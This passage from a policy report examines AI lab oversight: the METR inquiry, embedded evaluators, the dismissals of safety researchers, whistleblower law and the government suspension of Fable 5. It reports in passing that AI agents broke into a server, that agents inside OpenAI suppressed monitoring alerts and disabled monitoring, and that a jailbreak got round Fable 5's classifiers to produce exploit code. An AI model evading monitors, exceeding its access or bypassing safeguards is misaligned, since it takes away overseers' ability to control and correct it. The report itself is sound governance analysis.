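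OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what METR noted in the text. Such a statement helps readers judge a redacted report if they trust the evaluator.

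METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit for the analysis. Fees therefore can't explain the pressure it felt, but an unpaid evaluator can still feel pressure if it needs the lab's permission to come back.

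A commenter on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI rather than METR, and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If labs wouldn't grant it, the commenter wanted a law requiring them to submit to an investigation after any sufficiently severe incident. Such a law would remove the pressure METR described, because the investigator wouldn't need the lab's invitation.

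Even this limited inquiry had large effects. It laid the groundwork for what Hindustan Times called "the first great national panic over AI safety". An Anthropic researcher who called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" resigned publicly within days. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed slowing down the most advanced research, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. By the end of the month METR's president had given written testimony to the US Senate, as METR's *Updates* records. These effects can't all be attributed to METR, because the break-in had been public since mid-July and OpenAI wrote its own account. But the alarm spread after the detailed findings came out, which suggests that people were more worried by what the agents did and why than by the news that an attack had happened.

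### The agreements that followed

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The labs first tried to keep significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, and in October 2026 it announced an arrangement with six METR employees. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators followed in November. Of these, the agreement with Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms.

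| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware, and internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | Selected models and saved training versions, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Excluded subjects | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on security, technical or intellectual property grounds |
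| Conversations with staff | Employees should share information, except on excluded subjects | Free with approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them in public without revealing the content | Can cover the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |
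| Attestation | No such condition reported | Needed before Apollo publishes what employees told it, unless it can establish the point independently |

The Russian technology site The Geek is the source for the grounds on which OpenAI may limit access. Most of Apollo's other terms come from Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes.

The last row is the most unusual. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise, OpenAI must formally attest that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the employee said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company the most control over facts that exist only in people's memories, which may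 include an unrecorded objection from a meeting.

The rule about approved employees adds to the problem, because employees who aren't on the list know that if they approach Apollo, OpenAI will hear about it before they can discuss anything substantive. Hindustan Times quotes Korbak as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That helps if Apollo already knows whom to ask for, but it helps less if Apollo is trying to find an engineer who noticed something odd.

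OpenAI's other agreements are narrower or have a different purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than auditing, and thezvi likewise compares it to contract work.

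Critics say none of this is what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short but welcomes them because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit capable evaluators. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September, which calls for independent assessments, rather than to Altman's pledge. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

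The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without a list. Anthropic has come closer to meeting that wording, but only for METR. Its other evaluators have lower tiers of access, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have a narrow task and need approval to publish. The METR arrangement is also small. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He thought six were better than none, but wanted the number to grow as the models become more capable.

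### The case for confidentiality

The labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before OpenAI had fixed it would have helped the people the safeguards were meant to stop. Details of how a lab trains its models may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and the labs worry that evaluators could leak them deliberately or take them to a new job. The field is small enough to make this a realistic concern. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, for example, that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

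Evaluators can also be hacked. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed its systems. According to its *Updates*, METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive either time. But attackers who can't break into a lab might try its evaluators instead.

A lab can address some of these concerns without controlling evaluators' conclusions. In a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that ended in August, researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, used devices that never left OpenAI's premises and were accompanied throughout. These precautions make theft harder without preventing criticism. However, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups published only a broad summary of a 61-page report and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They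 also hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found, which left readers in much the same position as with GPT-5.5.

Disputes over access are hardest to resolve when a lab's secrets are also evidence about safety. Anthropic excludes model architecture from METR's access because it considers the risk of a leak high. But some of the new architectures that worry safety researchers would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may notice that a model has become harder to monitor, but have trouble telling whether a change in training would help or whether the architecture makes the problem permanent. As a compromise, a lab could let one or two people inspect the architecture on its premises and publish only their judgement of how it affects monitoring. The lab would still run some risk of a leak, and the public would have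 to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Relying on an AI lab for money or access can threaten an outside evaluator's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, and some decline. METR says it takes no funding from the leading labs, and it raised about $71 million in commitments from other funders in the six months to August 2026. Between 22 September and 5 November, it published four evaluations of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, systems or risk reports. But it couldn't have done the same work without access, which the labs could refuse next time.

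The labs also choose their evaluators. A lab that wanted an easy review could pick a lenient group, and even if it picks a strict one, outsiders can't be sure why. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though METR's spokesperson said he did so only after the inquiry had ended. Other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator can therefore be suspected of being both too friendly to the labs and too hostile to their products, and both suspicions are hard to dispel when the lab has picked it.

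### What happened when pollution auditors changed paymasters

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

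For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers made surprise visits to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney. Independent measurements arranged by the researchers showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the choice of auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement.

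The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

The finding about who chooses the auditor is the easiest to apply to AI. Labs could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and someone else could assign evaluators to labs. The assignment couldn't be as random as in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and some would have conflicts of interest or lack the right expertise. But labs could no longer reward lenient evaluators with more work or punish strict ones by not inviting them back. Changing how evaluators are paid would do less, at least for METR, which already refuses the labs'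 money.

Surprise visits are harder to copy, because an engineer can remeasure the dust in a chimney but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The nearest equivalent is to test outside evaluators, as well as a lab's own reviewers, on models with planted faults. This would check their skill and honesty on known problems, though perhaps not on the kind nobody has thought of. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy.

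There are two larger differences. Gujarat's auditors could measure the emissions but misreported them. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, and their more obvious problem is the limits on what they are allowed to see and publish. The second difference is that the auditors' readings went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Apollo and METR will give their findings to OpenAI, the company they are judging, and a redacted version to the public, but OpenAI can release the model whatever they find.

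## Dismissals, resignations and public warnings by safety staff

Outside evaluators depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them. An employee who thinks a lab is making a dangerous mistake can argue with colleagues, leave or say nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called arguing from inside "voice" and leaving "exit". Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its most persistent critics. Hirschman argued that loyalty can keep these people in the organisation long enough to argue for change.

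A researcher who leaves a lab because its models might cause a catastrophe still has to live with that risk, unlike a customer who switches car brands, so she has a reason to stay even if the lab is getting worse. Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House official, who described how officials opposed to the Vietnam War became tolerated dissenters with a familiar role. President Johnson greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Once people expect an objection, they can discount it almost as easily when it is sincere as when it comes from a devil's advocate.

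### Why people keep quiet

Suppose the hypothetical tester who saw a model break into a neighbouring server values a proper fix as much as a year's pay, and that losing her job, along with shares she doesn't own yet, would cost her two years' pay. If there is a 10% chance that executives will act on her objection, it is worth making only if the chance of dismissal is below 5%. If the chance that they will act is 40%, that limit rises to 20%. A lab can therefore get more warnings by punishing fewer of the people who raise them or by acting on more of what they report.

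Employees seem to consider both sides of this calculation, though few would actually do it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their reasons included fear of being punished, looking like troublemakers or damaging relationships, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference.

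Employees' fear of retaliation has some basis. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having to accept very different duties. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and they come from cases serious enough to become public. The risk is probably lower for someone who only complains to a manager.

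### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes what each had been doing. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, and he was METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

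An argument about how future models should reason preceded the dismissals. During the summer, employees at several AI companies discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, Hindustan Times reports. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

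The idea depended on an agreement between companies, because a lab that gave up the new designs alone might fall behind its rivals. Negotiating that agreement required talking to outsiders. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy that contained no company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

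On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also worried publicly about a race towards models that people can't monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

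Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's public explanation of 9 October. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The researchers dispute most of this.

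| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | It suspected the three of passing design secrets to an outside safety researcher | They shared no secrets and weren't The Information's source; Greenblatt also denies leaking to reporters | Who spoke to The Information |
| Contact with evaluators | The violations went further than this | Korbak was told only that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, although talking to METR was his job | Which messages broke which rule |
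| Signal | The company hadn't approved it, but this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs |
| An executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem | Wang had old access from recruiting work, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | What OpenAI thinks she did wrong |

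Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired all three after they had pressed for more openness or more caution, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Researchers who work with outsiders have more opportunities to break information rules, and they may be more likely to criticise the company. A lab could therefore enforce its rules evenly and still dismiss a disproportionate number of its critics. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal in the same way but had never objected to anything.

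OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking the accusation. The researchers say they didn't get a written explanation either. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason he received was verbal and didn't specify what he had said or when. He believes he was really fired for his months of warnings about monitorability. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he thought OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Both men know what they said inside the company, but they can only infer why executives acted.

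The letter went to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to stop making models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring them, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, KJZZ reports. So the two sides disagree much more about the dismissals than about the stated policy.

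The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR signed an agreement with the company in November. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

### How a dismissal could make a lab less safe

The researchers argue that their dismissal is having a chilling effect on former colleagues. They reason that unclear rules make employees afraid, so employees report fewer problems and the lab finds dangerous behaviour later than it would have, though each of these steps could be wrong.

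The evidence that people are afraid comes mostly from Korbak, who says colleagues have told him they now fear talking to outsiders and raising safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he also has an interest in the story. OpenAI's research leaders responded that spirited criticism happens every day and that they will remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Employees didn't all fall silent, since more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Mills for her November article. But if fear leads employees to take their objections to the press instead of raising them in meetings, the people running the tests may learn less about those objections, although the public may learn more.

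Better evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from other workplaces. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with more approachable nurse managers recorded more medication errors. Nurses in the stricter units apparently made errors too but did not report them. Eight units is a small sample, and AI lab staff can find new jobs more easily than most nurses, so they may be harder to frighten.

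Whether fewer reports delay detection depends on how many people can see the problem. Suppose five employees notice that a model is hiding its actions, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 3%. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 25%, the chance that nobody does rises to 24%. If only one employee has noticed, the same fear raises the chance that the problem goes unreported from 50% to 75%. In practice, employees also influence each other's decisions, so a single dismissal could silence all five.

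Automated monitors, which could make up for employees' silence, have also failed. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Employees also see things that official checkers miss. They exposed 17% of the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, while auditors exposed 10%. Fear of speaking doesn't explain every late discovery. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. That was in July, when the three researchers say people at OpenAI still felt free to speak.

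### Secrets, and rules for talking to outsiders

OpenAI had good reasons to look for the leaker, because a leak can damage safety as well as help competitors. If rivals hear that Astra became more powerful by revealing less of its reasoning, they may copy the technique. That is the race Pachocki and the three researchers all say they want to prevent. Korbak and colleagues write that the article undermined their work. Disappearing messages also make an inquiry harder. They protect a conversation from hackers, but an investigator can't tell afterwards whether the missing messages contained confidential information, such as a model design.

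Clear rules could protect both company secrets and employees' conversations with outsiders. They would list the subjects employees may not discuss outside the company, such as unreleased designs and unfixed security flaws, and specify who can approve exceptions. Approval should be in writing and cover specific documents as well as people. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal. If OpenAI had recorded which version he could send, a reviewer could now compare it with what he sent.

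A lab should also provide an approved channel that keeps messages, so that nobody has to choose between talking to an evaluator on Signal and not talking at all. New restrictions should apply only from the day the lab announces them. According to the letter, OpenAI was making its policies in real time during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. An employee who immediately reports an accidental breach should normally get a warning for a first mistake, because otherwise the next person who makes one will hide it. For serious breaches, the lab could give the employee written reasons and let someone outside the management chain, perhaps a board committee, examine the evidence in confidence.

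Even good rules would leave some hard cases. An employee may think that the information the lab keeps secret is itself the danger, for instance that a new design has made a model unreadable. She then needs at least someone outside the lab, such as a regulator, whom she can tell even if the lab objects.

### What leaving has changed

Anthropic is the largest result so far of people leaving an AI lab. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues, some of whom had helped build GPT-3. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that he preferred to build his own company with people he trusted. OpenAI lost senior researchers who cared about safety, which is the pattern Hirschman described.

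Anthropic then gave other labs a safety framework to copy, publishing its first in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own. But the founders' departure from OpenAI also added another company that could release an unsafe model when the others held back. Anthropic's example would have to make the whole industry considerably more careful to offset this, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if the founders had stayed.

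The 2024 departures changed less at OpenAI. By May, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained about computing power, although OpenAI had promised his team 20% of what it had. Leike soon joined Anthropic. Of the ten people who had contributed to the substance of a December 2023 safety grants announcement, only three were still at OpenAI. The company disbanded Leike's team, so the departures did not settle the dispute over resources in the team's favor.

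The resignations made it less financially risky to criticise OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher there, gave up his equity to remain free to speak. Vox then reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked labs to protect people who warn about risks.

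In April 2024 OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said it was a document of safety and security ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI disputed his account of his departure. If he is right about the document, OpenAI and its employees already disagreed in 2024 about what employees could share for feedback, and the rules were still not clear enough two years later.

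#### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 had much more public effect, although he wasn't on a safety team. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had been at Anthropic for four months. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, but still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In a post that drew more than 170 million views, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

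Coxon disclosed no secret and rejects the label of whistleblower. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected pressure to race would eventually lead labs to cut corners. He gave investigators no specific violation to check, but he made public a worry that researchers had mostly discussed among themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger said this without resigning, which suggests that at least a senior employee at Anthropic could voice such fears publicly.

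Within days of Coxon's post, senators were citing him, and Amodei and Altman had endorsed slowing down. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026 and gave safety concerns as the main reason. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had appeared less than two weeks before his post, so the effect of his warning is hard to separate from that of the facts behind it. Anthropic probably lost little institutional memory, since the one researcher it lost was a recent hire.

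Some of Coxon's publicity was organised. The news site Pirate Wires reported that he had worked with DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement. It had a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and two people who knew of the arrangement confirmed the work. On the same day, the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a partisan commentary, treats this as proof that he misled the public. Coxon also told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, though he acknowledged gathering about 10 people in a group chat to spread it.

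The email is from the day after the post, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Post. It is harder to reconcile with his answer to Baier, unless he didn't know what the firm was doing. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Professional help could explain part of the attention he got, and an incomplete answer is a reason to check his other statements about himself. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the Pirate Wires report doesn't show that he invented his warnings.

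#### David Robinson

OpenAI probably lost more knowledge when David Robinson left. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and wanted labs to learn from experts in nuclear power and aviation. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

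Robinson also thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit because voice had little chance of success. His essay gave outsiders an informed view of the launch process, but no specific change at OpenAI can be traced to it. Whoever replaces him on the next safety report may not know which objections came up in the previous 12.

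### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, but safety staff's most serious concern may be about something legal. Neither California nor the EU, for example, forbids labs from building a model whose reasoning people can't read. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, partly solves this problem by also protecting people who report certain dangers. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California's law in some respects.

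| | California | European Union | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
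| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, in either order | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Telling the public | Not protected by the act | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger or no action after an earlier report | Not protected by the bill |

In California, a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hypothetical tester has a specific model and behaviour to report, but she needs reasonable cause to connect a break-in on a test server with harm on that scale. If a colleague fears that the next generation of models will be harder to monitor, the possible harm is large enough, but the danger may not be specific.

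In Europe, both would have to connect their concern to a legal duty. They may be able to, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The whistleblower directive also protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that she was reporting a breach, even if she was wrong. It will help labs' employees in Europe more than those in the United States.

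The October dismissals show another gap in California's act, which doesn't include outside evaluators among the people an employee can tell. The act wouldn't protect a conversation with METR in itself, though it might protect objections the researchers made to their managers. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private, which could help establish whose account is true.

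California also requires large developers to give safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the employee on its response every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter. This channel could matter more than the right to sue, because it raises the chance that employees are heard before anyone loses a job. It would do little for Robinson's complaint about culture, which would be hard to report as a specific danger.

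Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would let employees seek reinstatement and double back pay, and it doesn't require the danger they report to threaten a minimum number of lives. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Whistleblowing may reduce misconduct, though the evidence for this comes from corporate finance. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that accounting irregularities and aggressive tax practices became less common at companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations to the US government, compared with similar companies. The difference lasted at least two years. However, the accused companies may have been at an unusually bad point when the employees complained,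 in which case they would have improved somewhat anyway.

Reports that stay inside a company may help too. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied hotline records from American companies. Companies with one standard deviation more internal reports had about 7% fewer lawsuits pending and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years. The reports may not be the cause, since better-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, the result gives executives reason to doubt that few safety reports mean there is little to worry about.

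## When a government contests a release or an incident

Warnings about a model sometimes reach officials who can take it off the market. On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. By Friday night nobody could use the model. Amazon was an unlikely source because it is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials before the government acted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

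The course of such a dispute depends on what officials learn, who tells them, what standard they apply, what they can order, and how long they have to decide. In June 2026, officials had a report from one company, no agreed standard to apply, a legal power designed for exports, and about a day to decide.

### Fable 5 leaves the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, but with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that could help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

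Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department now required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

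The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the day after it that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak exposed no capabilities that other models lacked. Both accounts may be true, since Amodei could have refused because he didn't think the model needed fixing.

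Anthropic and the government also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. A source close to Anthropic first said that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Two days later, Anthropic was claiming explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Not objecting is different from approving, because an official who doesn't object may not have read the notice. A lab that wants to rely on the government's consent should get it in writing, with the model and safeguards named.

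The public evidence about the jailbreak mostly favours Anthropic. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. Its 12 June statement also described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the company didn't mention the exploit code until 30 June.

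The officials didn't have most of this evidence on Friday afternoon. They could reasonably have worried that a trick that produced one simple exploit might also produce dangerous ones. Suppose they put the chance of that at 5%, and thought that leaving a dangerous model on sale would do as much harm as 100 days of needless suspension. By the rule for weighing misses against false stops, a suspension is worthwhile if it lasts less than 0.05 × 100 / 0.95, or about five days. On these invented numbers, the officials would have been right to suspend the model over the weekend and look again on Monday, but not to commit to 19 days.

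Fable 5 returned after 19 days. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day with a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, which Anthropic considers a minor problem. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

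### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic's main objection was that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no lab could release a new one, since nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. On that view, a jailbreak is more serious when the underlying model is more dangerous, whereas Anthropic holds that its seriousness depends on how much of the model's dangerous capability it actually makes available.

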